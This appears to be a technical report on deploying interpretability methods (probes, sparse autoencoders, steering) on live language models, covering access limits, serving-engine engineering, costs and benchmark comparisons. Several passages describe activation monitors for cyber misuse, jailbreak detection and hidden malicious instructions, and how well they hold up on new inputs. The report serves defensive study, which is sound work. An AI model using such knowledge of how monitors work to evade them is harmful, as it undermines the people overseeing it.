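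Choosing not to look inside a model can also create legal risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. A patient's lawyer could make the same argument about probes if they became cheap and reliable. Courts usually give more weight to customary practice in medicine than in shipping, so a hospital is unlikely to lose a case for not using probes until other hospitals have started using them.

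## What deployers can access, and the tools and skills they need

A hospital can't put a probe on a model it gets through a closed service. It can if it has downloaded the model's weights, but most research software for reading activations isn't suited to a live product. Engineers have made a lot of progress on the software problem during 2026, but not on the lack of access to closed models.

### Four levels of access

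| Access | What the deployer receives | What the deployer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answer, sometimes with a summary of the model's reasoning | Output tests, or a probe on a separate open model that reads the text |
| Token probabilities | A probability for each token the model wrote | Rough confidence scores |
| Fine-tuning through a service | A customised model that the provider runs | Change the model's behaviour, but not read its activations |
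| Full weights | The model itself | Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering, patching and circuit analysis |

A clinic with access only to a model's text can edit a patient's record and run the model again, give the summary to an LLM judge, or apply a probe to a second, open model, as Rathmayr and colleagues did.

Token probabilities are also outputs. If the clinic's tool wrote "negative" with a probability of only 0.55, a doctor might want to check that word. But the low probability may reflect uncertainty about the scan, or just a choice between "negative" and "clear", which mean the same thing here. A model can also produce a made-up finding with a probability close to 1.

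The strongest closed models often don't provide even token probabilities. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests for them work only when the model's reasoning is switched off, which isn't possible in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that wants probabilities has to use a smaller or older model, such as GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off. Some earlier models had problems too. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer could get the probabilities of several alternative tokens from GPT-5.1, but the same request caused server errors on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

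Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, mainly so that they can test and compare models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists token probabilities among the settings that this method ignores without an error message, so developers whose product relied on them would have to notice that they were missing. The method doesn't return Claude's reasoning either, and developers who want a summary of it have to use Anthropic's own interface.

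Fine-tuning through a service lets a deployer change a model without seeing inside it. A clinic could train the model to put a question mark after doubtful findings, but it would have to test the question marks like any other output. OpenAI is also withdrawing this level of access. *Deprecations*, its list of products due for closure, shows that organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026. Existing customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, though their customised models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

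The methods that interpretability researchers mostly use require a model's full weights. Ahsan and colleagues needed the weights to patch a patient's gender into OLMo, and Onami and colleagues needed them to switch off neurons. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, so most couldn't have tried either experiment on their own product.

A team can study an open model without owning the hardware to run it. NNsight, a research library, lets people write short Python programs that read or change a model's activations, and the research service NDIF runs these programs on open models it hosts. This makes it cheaper to find out whether a probe is worth building. NDIF doesn't give teams access to the activations of closed models, and a clinic would need permission to send patients' notes to an outside service.

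Closed providers could offer partial access by running a customer's probe themselves and returning only its score, which would reveal far less than sharing the weights. OpenAI already monitors GPT-6 Astra's traffic for misalignment and triggers alerts, although its guide doesn't specify whether the monitor uses activations or text.

### Why research libraries don't fit a live product

Researchers usually load a model and run one experiment. A live product has many users at once and runs its model on a serving engine, software such as vLLM or SGLang that shares the graphics processors (GPUs) among them. Serving engines use several shortcuts to run fast, and each one makes the model's activations harder to get.

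One shortcut is to process many requests together. Suppose user A sends a six-token question while the model is answering users B and C. In a single pass, the engine processes A's six tokens along with one token each for B and C, so each layer produces eight rows of activations. Rows 1 to 6 belong to A, row 7 to B and row 8 to C. By the next pass, B's answer is complete and user D has sent a four-token question. Row 1 now belongs to A, row 2 to C, and rows 3 to 6 to D. A probe that kept reading row 6 would switch from A's question to D's without warning, and in a hospital it could flag the wrong patient's summary.

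Another shortcut, called a CUDA graph, records the GPU's sequence of operations once and replays it for every pass, without returning to the slower Python program that controls the GPU. Research libraries typically pause the model at some layer to run the researcher's Python code. The replay skips that code, so these libraries have to turn the shortcut off. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) measured how much steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B slows it down. The average delay between tokens rose by 154% with NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens, another popular research library. It rose by 1.2% with their own system, which puts the extra operations into the recorded sequence.

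Some of the numbers that researchers study never reach the GPU's main memory. Attention scores determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and fast engines compute these scores in small blocks that they immediately discard. In tests by Blum and colleagues, recomputing the scores increased the delay between tokens by 22.7%. Their modified version, which keeps only the scores above a threshold, increased it by 4.9%.

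These problems grew out of a difference in purpose, and for years few people worked on them. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, trace their IBM project to a colleague's question, "Do your techniques work on vLLM?" The standard version of vLLM doesn't let users read or change the activations the team needed. As recently as April, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) described interpretability methods as largely incompatible with realistic use of models above 10 billion parameters spread over several GPUs. That description is already out of date, because Blum and colleagues ran probes and steering on a 123-billion-parameter model across eight GPUs.

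### What Undercurrent adds

*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a free library of about 10,800 lines of code for running probes on live traffic. The library supplies no probes, so its size shows how much a team has to build around a probe before using it this way.

It first has to work out which request and token each row of activations belongs to. Before each pass, vLLM has a count of how many tokens of each request it has already processed (c) and how many it is about to process. Counting rows and tokens from 0, row k of a request's share of the batch is token c + k of that request. If c + k is at least the length of the question in tokens, the token belongs to the answer. In the example above, the engine has processed six of A's tokens before the second pass, so A's only row in that pass is token 6, the first token of the answer.

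The library also has to read the right numbers. In vLLM, each layer of a Llama-style model returns two lists of numbers, which the engine adds together later. If a team trained its probe on the sum, as researchers usually do, and then deployed it on the first list alone, it would get meaningless scores and no error message. Khatri adds the two lists and checks that the sum is within 0.1% of what a standard research set-up records.

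An inline probe makes the model wait for each score and can stop an answer partway through. On vLLM, the model usually outputs at least one more token before stopping, and a slow probe delays every request in the batch. The team must decide in advance what to do if the probe takes too long. A safety filter might stop the answer, while a quality monitor would let it continue.

A probe can also run alongside the model, taking activations from a queue. If the queue fills up, the library must either discard activations or slow the model down. Khatri tested both options with a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. When the library discarded activations that didn't fit, the model wrote at roughly its normal speed, but the probe missed about half the tokens. When the library kept everything, the model's output rate fell by 53%. A clinic that wanted every word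 of a summary checked would have to accept the delay or build a faster probe.

The library is less mature than the "production-grade" in the paper's title suggests. Khatri labels the vLLM part experimental. It works with only one minor version of vLLM and has been validated only with a single worker process. It also needs CUDA graphs turned off, which gives up the speed that Blum and colleagues took care to preserve. Khatri measured overhead only on a laptop, using GPT-2, a small, old model. The differences were too small to separate from noise, and Khatri makes no claim about GPUs. The paper is better evidence of what a live probe requires than of how well this one performs. IBM's plug-in keeps CUDA graphs on by default and comes with demonstrations that include two hallucination probes.

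### The cost of a probe in use

Reflection AI, a US company that develops open models, has published measurements from a much larger system, its 501-billion-parameter model Beam. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam. The probe reads the 5,120 activations that enter one layer and updates a running memory of the conversation at each token. It has about 350,000 parameters, less than a millionth as many as Beam.

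Alfano and colleagues ran Beam on four GPUs with SGLang and released each token to the user only after a probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on a fifth GPU reduced total output by 0.6%. When the probe shared one of the original four, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

The 0.6% figure leaves out the price of the fifth GPU. Suppose four GPUs produce 100 units of text without a probe, or 25 each. With a fifth GPU to run the probe, the total is 99.4, or 19.9 per GPU, which is 20% less. If the probe shares the original four GPUs instead, they produce 95.2, or 23.8 each. A company that pays by the GPU would do better to share, unless it had many more GPUs that a single probe GPU could serve, or the wait for the first token mattered a great deal.

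The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful requests and actions in its test conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large open model that read the text as an LLM judge. The team set both the probe and Kimi K3 to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate set. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it was trained on more than a million labelled examples, while Kimi K3 had only a single prompt. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other LLM judges outperformed the probe when the team allowed few false alarms.

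Those labels are probably a greater obstacle for a clinic than the computing. Asgari and colleagues needed 50 doctors to check about 13,000 sentences, and Reflection AI's training set is about 80 times larger. The company used another language model to label it. A clinic could also use a language model to label invented test results, but the probe would then learn that model's mistakes. The clinic might manage with far less data. Khatri trained a simple probe for toxic comments on 1,400 examples and reached an AUC of about 0.85 on GPT-2, which is respectable for an exercise but not good enough to rely on.

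More ambitious internal methods add more delay and use more memory. Blum and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder on one layer increased the delay between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, depending on the model, and autoencoders on five layers by 13.5% to 42.8%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, five autoencoders took up 11.5 gigabytes on every GPU. This memory would otherwise hold the conversations in progress, so the engine could serve about 35 requests at a time instead of 50.

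Copying activations out of the GPU for storage or later study means moving a lot of data. At two bytes per number, one layer of Beam produces about 10 kilobytes per token. A server handling 50,000 tokens a second would produce about 0.5 gigabytes a second from one such layer and 30 gigabytes a second from sixty, which is close to the limit of a common type of connection between a GPU and the main processor. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies activations in the background and lets the operator choose what to drop when the connection is full. The system slowed offline processing by 0.4% to 6.8% and live use by about 6% on average.

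Yu and colleagues argue that few people use activations in real time because the infrastructure is poor, not because demand is lacking. They are surely right about the infrastructure, but their evidence of demand comes mostly from research papers. The software teams in the surveys didn't report wanting activations, though few researchers asked them about it, and most of the teams answered before these tools appeared. A new survey of teams that run open models would be a fairer test of demand, because a simple probe no longer has to slow a product down much.

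Companies can also buy help. Goodfire, an interpretability company, described in October 2026 how it had built monitors for cyber misuse on Kimi K3, the open model that Harvey used to build its legal model. But Alfano and colleagues note that Goodfire hasn't openly released the software that connects the monitors to a serving engine.

### Changing to a new model

A team can rerun its old tests on a new model but has to retrain a probe, because the probe's formula, w · h + b, multiplies each number in w by the activation in the same position. If someone shuffled the order of the numbers in every list of activations and rearranged the model's weights to match, the model would write exactly the same text and get the same result on every output test. The probe would produce nonsense, because it would multiply each number in w by the wrong activation. Two models from separate training runs differ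 by much more than a shuffle, and nobody has a list that matches the positions in one model to the positions in the other.

Khatri warns that even a new version of the same model can make a probe less accurate. Other internal findings are also tied to a particular model. To detect malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, the IBM plug-in uses a file that lists the positions of 41 attention heads (the parts of a layer that compute attention scores), and the list applies to only one model. Ko and colleagues hope developers will share such files, which would save each team from making its own, but every new model still needs one.

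The team can reuse its labelled text with the new model. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe partly on conversations that other models had written, which they ran through Beam to record its activations. A clinic could likewise take the summaries its doctors had marked, run them through the new model, and fit w and b again. It would also have to choose a new threshold and check the probe on summaries written by the new model, since these might contain different kinds of invention. This is a modest job for a simple probe. Khatri's exercise took about four minutes per run on a laptop, nearly all of it spent recording activations, though a large model would take longer. A sparse autoencoder would take much more work, because the team would have to retrain it and work out again what its features meant.

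Prompts and output tests also need revising when a model is upgraded. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question before it continues, and supplies new prompt wording to discourage this. A test written for an immediate answer would count the question as a failure, even when asking was sensible. The model also tends to use more lists and tables, which could cause a test for an exact phrase to fail. Anthropic likewise advises developers who have tuned a prompt for OpenAI's models to consider reworking it for Claude.

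The software that runs the tests can also be discontinued. OpenAI scheduled its own testing platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, and pointed customers to another tool. Moving a set of questions and expected answers is tedious, but people can read them and see what needs changing, whereas nobody can inspect the few thousand numbers in w and correct them by hand.

Deployers of closed models also have less say over when they upgrade. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but as little as two weeks for a preview. The first version of GPT-5, from August 2025, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. The teams that can use probes are those with open models, and they can keep the same weights for as long as they like, so they control how often they have to rebuild their probes.

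### Who can do the work

In *From Discovery to Adoption*, Ashtari and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners who worked with text data at a large technology company about how they found and adopted interpretability methods. Their tasks varied, but their difficulties were nearly identical. They struggled to turn practical problems into questions that a method could answer, and they had to investigate with colleagues from other parts of the company without standard ways of doing so. After a follow-up with seven practitioners, Ashtari and colleagues concluded that even self-described experts were "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular teaching as they worked.

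The study is now mainly of historical interest. It appeared in July 2023, before the serving tools described above, and covered one company with far more resources than a clinic or a small law firm. Orgad and colleagues still cited it in 2026 to support the claim that people outside the interpretability community often lack the expertise to use its methods. But the interviews suggest that people with that expertise found the methods hard to use too, which is more discouraging.

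Newer software removes some of the difficulty. Khatri's library lets a programmer attach a basic check to a model using a short settings file and a three-line function. But someone still has to choose the probe's design, layer and training settings first. Alfano and colleagues compared 648 combinations of these before settling on theirs, and IBM's plug-in leaves probe design entirely to the user. A clinic would need an engineer who could do this and doctors with time to mark invented findings. They would have to work closely together, because the engineer would rely on the doctors to tell plausible scan results from suspicious ones, while checking whether the probe has learned to detect invented scans or just the word "ultrasound" takes an engineer's skills.

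## Experiments comparing internal methods with simpler ones

A clinic with an engineer to build a probe and doctors to label its training data would still need to know whether the probe worked better than a good prompt. Researchers have run several such comparisons, mostly on open models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the results depend on the task. Prompting is clearly better than steering at changing what a model writes. Simple probes work well for detection, and sparse autoencoders have mostly failed to improve on them.

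### Changing what a model writes

Suppose the clinic wants its tool to mention drug allergies in every summary. It could say so in the prompt, fine-tune the model on summaries that mention allergies, or find a direction in the activations that represents allergies and strengthen it while the model writes. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all three approaches on two of Google's open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

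They drew 500 concepts from a public list of labels for sparse-autoencoder features. A concept might be the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions, and an LLM judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and reading fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

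S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A fluent answer that features the bridge but only half addresses the instruction scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the whole answer scores 0, so a method can't score well by making the model write incoherently about bridges. Stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well, whichever method supplied the direction, so Wu and colleagues chose the strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

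They also tested how well most of the methods could detect the same concepts in a text. These are the averages over both models:

| Method | How it works | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Describe the concept in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Train a small edit to the activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | Fine-tune a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
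| ReFT-r1 | Train one direction to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | Subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Use the feature whose label matches | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | Use the probe's list w as the direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | Ignore the model and count words | not applicable | 0.914 |

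In steering, prompting's lead over the sparse autoencoder was wider on the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the sparse autoencoder scored about 0.17 on both. Current models follow instructions much better than Gemma 2, so prompting's lead has probably grown.

Wu and colleagues class LoReFT, the runner-up, as fine-tuning, but it works by editing activations. Orgad and colleagues cite this family of methods as one inspired by interpretability findings, so a team that used LoReFT would benefit from interpretability research without having to interpret the model.

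Wrong labels may explain part of the sparse autoencoder's poor score. A language model writes each label after reading texts in which the feature is active, and if the label is wrong, strengthening the feature will add a concept other than the labeled one. In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by matching features with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, and keeping only the best matches. They also set the steering strength separately for each feature. On Gemma-2-9B, features from several of the forums then steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

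This is the best result in favour of sparse autoencoders since AxBench, but it is limited, and prompting still did better. The LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting did better on the new, simpler labels than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. A clinic also couldn't keep only the best matches, because it needs the feature for allergies whether or not that feature steers well.

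Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow prompts. This is a good objection when asking whether sparse autoencoders capture something real about a model. It doesn't matter to a deployer, because the developer has already done that training. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this, describing feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and less useful in production than in research.

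The experiments show only that a team that skipped steering would have lost little, not that software teams avoid it because they compared it with prompting. The teams in the surveys didn't report trying steering.

### Detecting what a text contains

In AxBench's detection test, the three best methods all used activations, and the differences between them could be due to chance. They scored slightly higher than an LLM judge that read the text. This is weak support for probes because counting words scored 0.914. A text about the Golden Gate Bridge usually contains the word "bridge", and the language model that wrote the test texts may have habitually used words that revealed the answer. The clinic's problem is harder because the words "leg ultrasound negative" are the same whether or not the scan took place.

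A team at Google DeepMind chose a more practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. In notes published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training probes on 4,046 prompts, some of which used jailbreaks (wordings designed to get round a model's refusals). They tested the probes on other sets of prompts, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. To make the test harder, they also made harmless requests look harmful, for instance by asking only for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

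An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe built on about 20 sparse-autoencoder features fitted the training data but did worse on those prompts, and a probe built on a single feature couldn't even fit the training data. The team had expected the sparse-autoencoder probes to handle new jailbreaks better, because using only a few meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns.

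One reason is that a sparse autoencoder loses information when it rewrites the activations. When the team trained a linear probe on the rewritten activations instead of the originals, the probe's AUC on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more basic fault. In tests on artificial data whose true features were known, the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

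After these and similar results, the DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The simpler method in the comparison was also an interpretability method, a probe on activations, although people sometimes cite the decision as evidence that interpretability was outperformed by something simpler. Smith and colleagues recommended linear probes as a way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little computation.

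Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader and more convincing test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, since harmful requests could have been an unlucky choice of task. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had made the front page, and ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

Their method simulates a practitioner choosing among five standard kinds of classifier that can work on activations. For each task, she tries all five on validation data, keeps the best one, and measures its AUC on separate test data. She then repeats the process with sparse-autoencoder probes added to the options. If these probes are useful, her test AUC should improve. Because she doesn't see the test data while choosing, the added probes can't improve her results just by giving her more chances to get lucky.

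With plenty of good data, a practitioner who could also choose sparse-autoencoder probes would have picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average result would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested four conditions in which they expected interpretable features to help: very little training data, very few positive examples, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. For the last two, they compared one sparse-autoencoder probe directly with an ordinary probe. Sparse-autoencoder probes gave no average improvement in any condition.

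A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Similarly, a hospital that relied on a feature labelled "invented test result" could miss invented results if the feature responded only to those in one format.

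Kantamneni and colleagues also found out why earlier work had looked more promising. Sparse-autoencoder probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets when both read just the last token of a text. When the sparse-autoencoder probes could draw on every token, they won 19.6% of the time. Once the ordinary probes could do so too, the figure dropped to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the project on the forum LessWrong, admits that the researchers were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared when they looked hard for a strong baseline. (The internet company Rakuten has since reported the opposite, with sparse-autoencoder probes doing better at detecting personal data.)

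Both teams did find sparse autoencoders helpful for checking data. At DeepMind, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included some questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team fixed the data before training any of the probes it reports, so the sparse autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's success.

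Kantamneni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a similar flaw in a set of human and AI-written texts, where the AI's texts more often ended in a full stop. They also found it with an ordinary probe, which responded mostly to punctuation when they ran it over millions of tokens of other text. The sparse autoencoder's advantage was convenience, because someone had already labelled its features.

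### Scoring a probe and a confidence score on the same answers

Both teams compared one kind of probe with another. Finding out whether a deployment team needs activations at all requires comparing a probe with a method that uses only outputs. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for factual errors in seven open models, using a much simpler method based on the model's confidence in its own words.

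The researchers first asked each model 500 trivia questions. A program marked an answer right if it exactly matched the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and words like "the". Both methods had to distinguish each model's right answers from its wrong ones.

The confidence score comes from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, so it requires no training. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36. Longer answers have smaller products, so the score needs a correction for length. A common correction is to take the nth root for an answer of n tokens, which here gives 0.36^(1/3), or about 0.71.

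The probe needs training. Roy and colleagues recorded each model's activations after it had read the question but before it wrote anything, and again at each of the next four steps. They compressed each list of activations to between 97 and 184 numbers and fitted a simple classifier to predict whether the answer was wrong. To stop the probe from scoring well by memorising the questions, they split the 500 questions into five groups, trained on four and scored the fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every group.

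Each answer now has two scores, and the last step is to see which one ranks wrong answers above right ones more often. Here is an invented example with six answers, where "doubt" is 1 minus the confidence score:

| Answer | Correct? | Doubt | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | No | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| C | No | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| D | Yes | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| E | Yes | 0.30 | 0.50 |
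| F | Yes | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Three wrong answers and three right ones make nine pairs. Doubt ranks the wrong answer higher in every pair except C with E, so its AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. The probe fails on two pairs, B with E and B with F, so its AUC is lower, at 7/9, or 0.78. But the probe ranks C, a mistake the model made with little doubt, above every right answer. Adding the two scores puts all nine pairs in the right order. Roy and colleagues recommend combining the methods for this reason, though they didn't test a combination.

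Their actual results were much less impressive for both methods:

| Model | Parameters | Probe (AUC) | Confidence (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
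| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probe in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. With 500 questions, each AUC is uncertain by about 0.05 in either direction, so the gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 could be due to chance, but the gaps for the two largest models, 0.101 and 0.081, probably aren't. (The abstract gives the larger gap as 0.157, which doesn't match the paper's results.) The comparison slightly favoured the probe, because Roy and colleagues reported its best result over the five points.

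In other experiments, the internal method did better. On Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times larger, Obeso and colleagues' probe for invented names and dates did much better than a measure that compares several sampled answers. In 2026, a cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million examples caught more of the harmful requests and actions in its test conversations than Kimi K3 did as an LLM judge. The amount of training data may explain some of the difference from Roy and colleagues' results, since their probes learned from only about 400 answers each. A confidence score needs no labelled examples, so it should compare best with a probe when labels are scarce.

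Access also limits confidence scores, because they need token probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide for GPT-6 Astra. A team using that model could run neither method in the table.

### Correcting the errors a probe finds

Roy and colleagues tested whether a probe that detects errors could also help fix them. They pushed the activations along the direction that distinguished wrong answers from right ones, at the layer where the probe worked best, just before the model began its answer. They tried six different strengths and directions of push, and none corrected a single wrong answer in any of the seven models.

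This fits AxBench, where the linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept and among the worst for steering. A plausible explanation is that the probe detects something that accompanies errors, such as the obscurity of the subject. Making the activations look as they do for a famous subject wouldn't supply a fact the model never learned. Steering has a better chance in principle with the clinic's tool, because the facts the tool needs are in the patient's notes, but Roy and colleagues didn't test summaries.

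A correction rate of exactly zero is also a little suspicious. The seven models gave roughly 2,400 wrong answers, and steering corrected none of them, even when the models chose their tokens partly at random. A second attempt at that many questions should produce a few right answers by luck. The steering may have damaged the answers or had some other fault. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they changed only one layer at one point in the text and that a different intervention might work. Their experiment is good evidence against this particular method but much weaker evidence against steering in general.

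### Whether explanations help people decide

An explanation, like a more accurate detector, is useful only if people make better decisions with it. Researchers can test this by showing people a mixture of good and bad outputs, giving explanations to half of the people, and counting how many of each kind of output the two groups accept. Suppose programmers without explanations accept 80 of 100 correct suggestions and 40 of 100 faulty ones. If programmers with explanations accept 90 correct suggestions and 50 faulty ones, the explanations have made them more trusting but no better at telling good code from bad.

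*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result. People judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the system's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did no better than those who saw only its confidence. The systems were much weaker than current language models, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to measure people's decisions as well as their opinions.

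Studies of explanations for code models have mostly measured opinions. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeQ, which looks for the smallest set of input tokens that leads the model to the same prediction as the full input. It starts with none and keeps adding whichever token raises the prediction's probability most. It then sorts the tokens into categories that programmers use, such as loops and conditionals, and adds up the results over thousands of examples. The results for a small Python model showed that it relied heavily on the code's surface structure and little on its logic.

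In a study of CodeQ, 37 people (22 students and 15 researchers) saw ten examples. Of these people, 84% thought CodeQ was useful for interpreting a model's output, and 56% thought it would help debug a model. Only 52% found the diagrams for code completion easy to read.

The participants also marked the tokens they thought had caused each output. Khati and colleagues compared these with CodeQ's choices by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. The overlap was 0.074 for code completion, which would be about 2 shared tokens out of 27, and 0.306 for writing tests. CodeQ's explanations could still be right, since a model may well rely on things a programmer would ignore, but we can't tell from the participants' approval whether they are. The participants had also judged whether each output was correct before seeing the explanations. Asking them again afterwards would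 have shown whether CodeQ helped, but the reported results cover only their opinions.

FeatureSHAP, the method in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, leaves out parts of a prompt in different combinations and measures how much the output changes. It doesn't need a model's internals, so it also works on closed models. The 37 people who rated it gave median scores of 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. Only 18.9% of them worked in industry, and nearly half were doctoral students.

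The paper's abstract says that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners make more informed decisions. The survey asked participants whether the highlighting would help them accept, change or reject an output, but nobody checked whether they chose correctly. One participant worried about being misled: "I might mistakenly accept generated code that does the highlighting things well".

Researchers also compared FeatureSHAP with simply asking a language model to rate the importance of each part of the prompt. They added an irrelevant passage to each prompt, kept the cases in which the output didn't change, and checked how much importance each method gave the passage. FeatureSHAP usually gave it less, but the margins were small, and in two of the eight comparisons the difference could have been due to chance. A developer who wanted only a rough idea of which instructions mattered could get it by asking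 a language model once.

### Jobs the benchmarks may leave out

Defenders of internal methods can argue that the benchmarks favour tasks that prompting already does well. This is true of AxBench's steering test, because one can simply ask a model to mention a bridge. Internal methods should have a better chance where asking doesn't work. Kantamneni and colleagues cite one such case, in which switching off sparse-autoencoder features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact codes for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues regard successes like this as mostly niche or contrived. The evidence is stronger for detection, where Rathmayr and colleagues' probes found unsupported content that the probed models failed to report when asked.

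There is good evidence that probes are cheaper and faster to run than an LLM judge. Alfano and colleagues' probe reduced the model's total output only slightly, whereas an LLM judge has to run a second language model over every conversation. Probes don't have this advantage over a confidence score, which uses probabilities the model already computes.

Probes can also give a warning before the model writes anything, which no output test can do. An assistant could use that warning to search for the answer first. But in the four models with more than a billion parameters that Roy and colleagues tested, a probe at that point had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.66. That is too weak for deciding whether to withhold medical advice, but it might be enough for deciding when to run a quick search, where a false alarm does little harm.

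The claim that probes cope better when the inputs change and nobody labels new data has the least support. The DeepMind probe's score of 0.999 on unfamiliar jailbreaks is encouraging, but the probes built for summaries by CH-Wang and colleagues and by Rathmayr and colleagues lost accuracy on new data. The DeepMind experiment compared probes only with other probes, so it can't show that an LLM judge would have done worse. A clinic opening a children's ward would have to compare probes with an LLM judge itself, on summaries of children's notes that its doctors had checked.

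## Citation studies and the incentives of researchers

Interpretability researchers could run a comparison like that for the clinic, but most work on other questions. Other language researchers often cite their papers, but hardly anyone in other fields uses methods that examine a model's components. A researcher who spent a year adapting such a method to a clinic's needs would probably get little professional credit for it.

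### Influence on other researchers

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) measured how interpretability research affects the rest of natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of 9,248 from the field's two main conferences between 2018 and 2023, the papers those cited, and the papers that cited them. They also surveyed 138 people and sorted 556 papers by theme, based on their titles and abstracts.

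One way to compare research areas is to calculate how often a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper from another area in the same year. In 2023, an interpretability paper had more citations than a machine translation paper 57.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Only papers on ethics and large language models did better that year. The lead over machine translation is small, but other researchers clearly don't ignore interpretability.

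Among papers from the two conferences, 63% of the 2,283 citations of interpretability papers came from other research areas, though that share isn't unusual. Papers on large language models drew 11.2% of their references from interpretability work, compared with 1.3% for papers on sentiment analysis.

Mosbach and colleagues also measured betweenness, which is how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. Interpretability papers had the second-highest median of any area, after papers on large language models. But a paper can score high because many different groups mention it in their introductions, so high betweenness is weak evidence that anyone used its findings.

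Researchers cite the leading interpretability papers mostly as background, and less often for their methods. Mosbach and colleagues checked whether any interpretability paper had strongly influenced the 50 most-cited papers from other areas, using a label that the search engine Semantic Scholar assigns automatically. They found no strong influence on 28 of the 50, and conclude that interpretability findings probably don't drive the field's most influential work.

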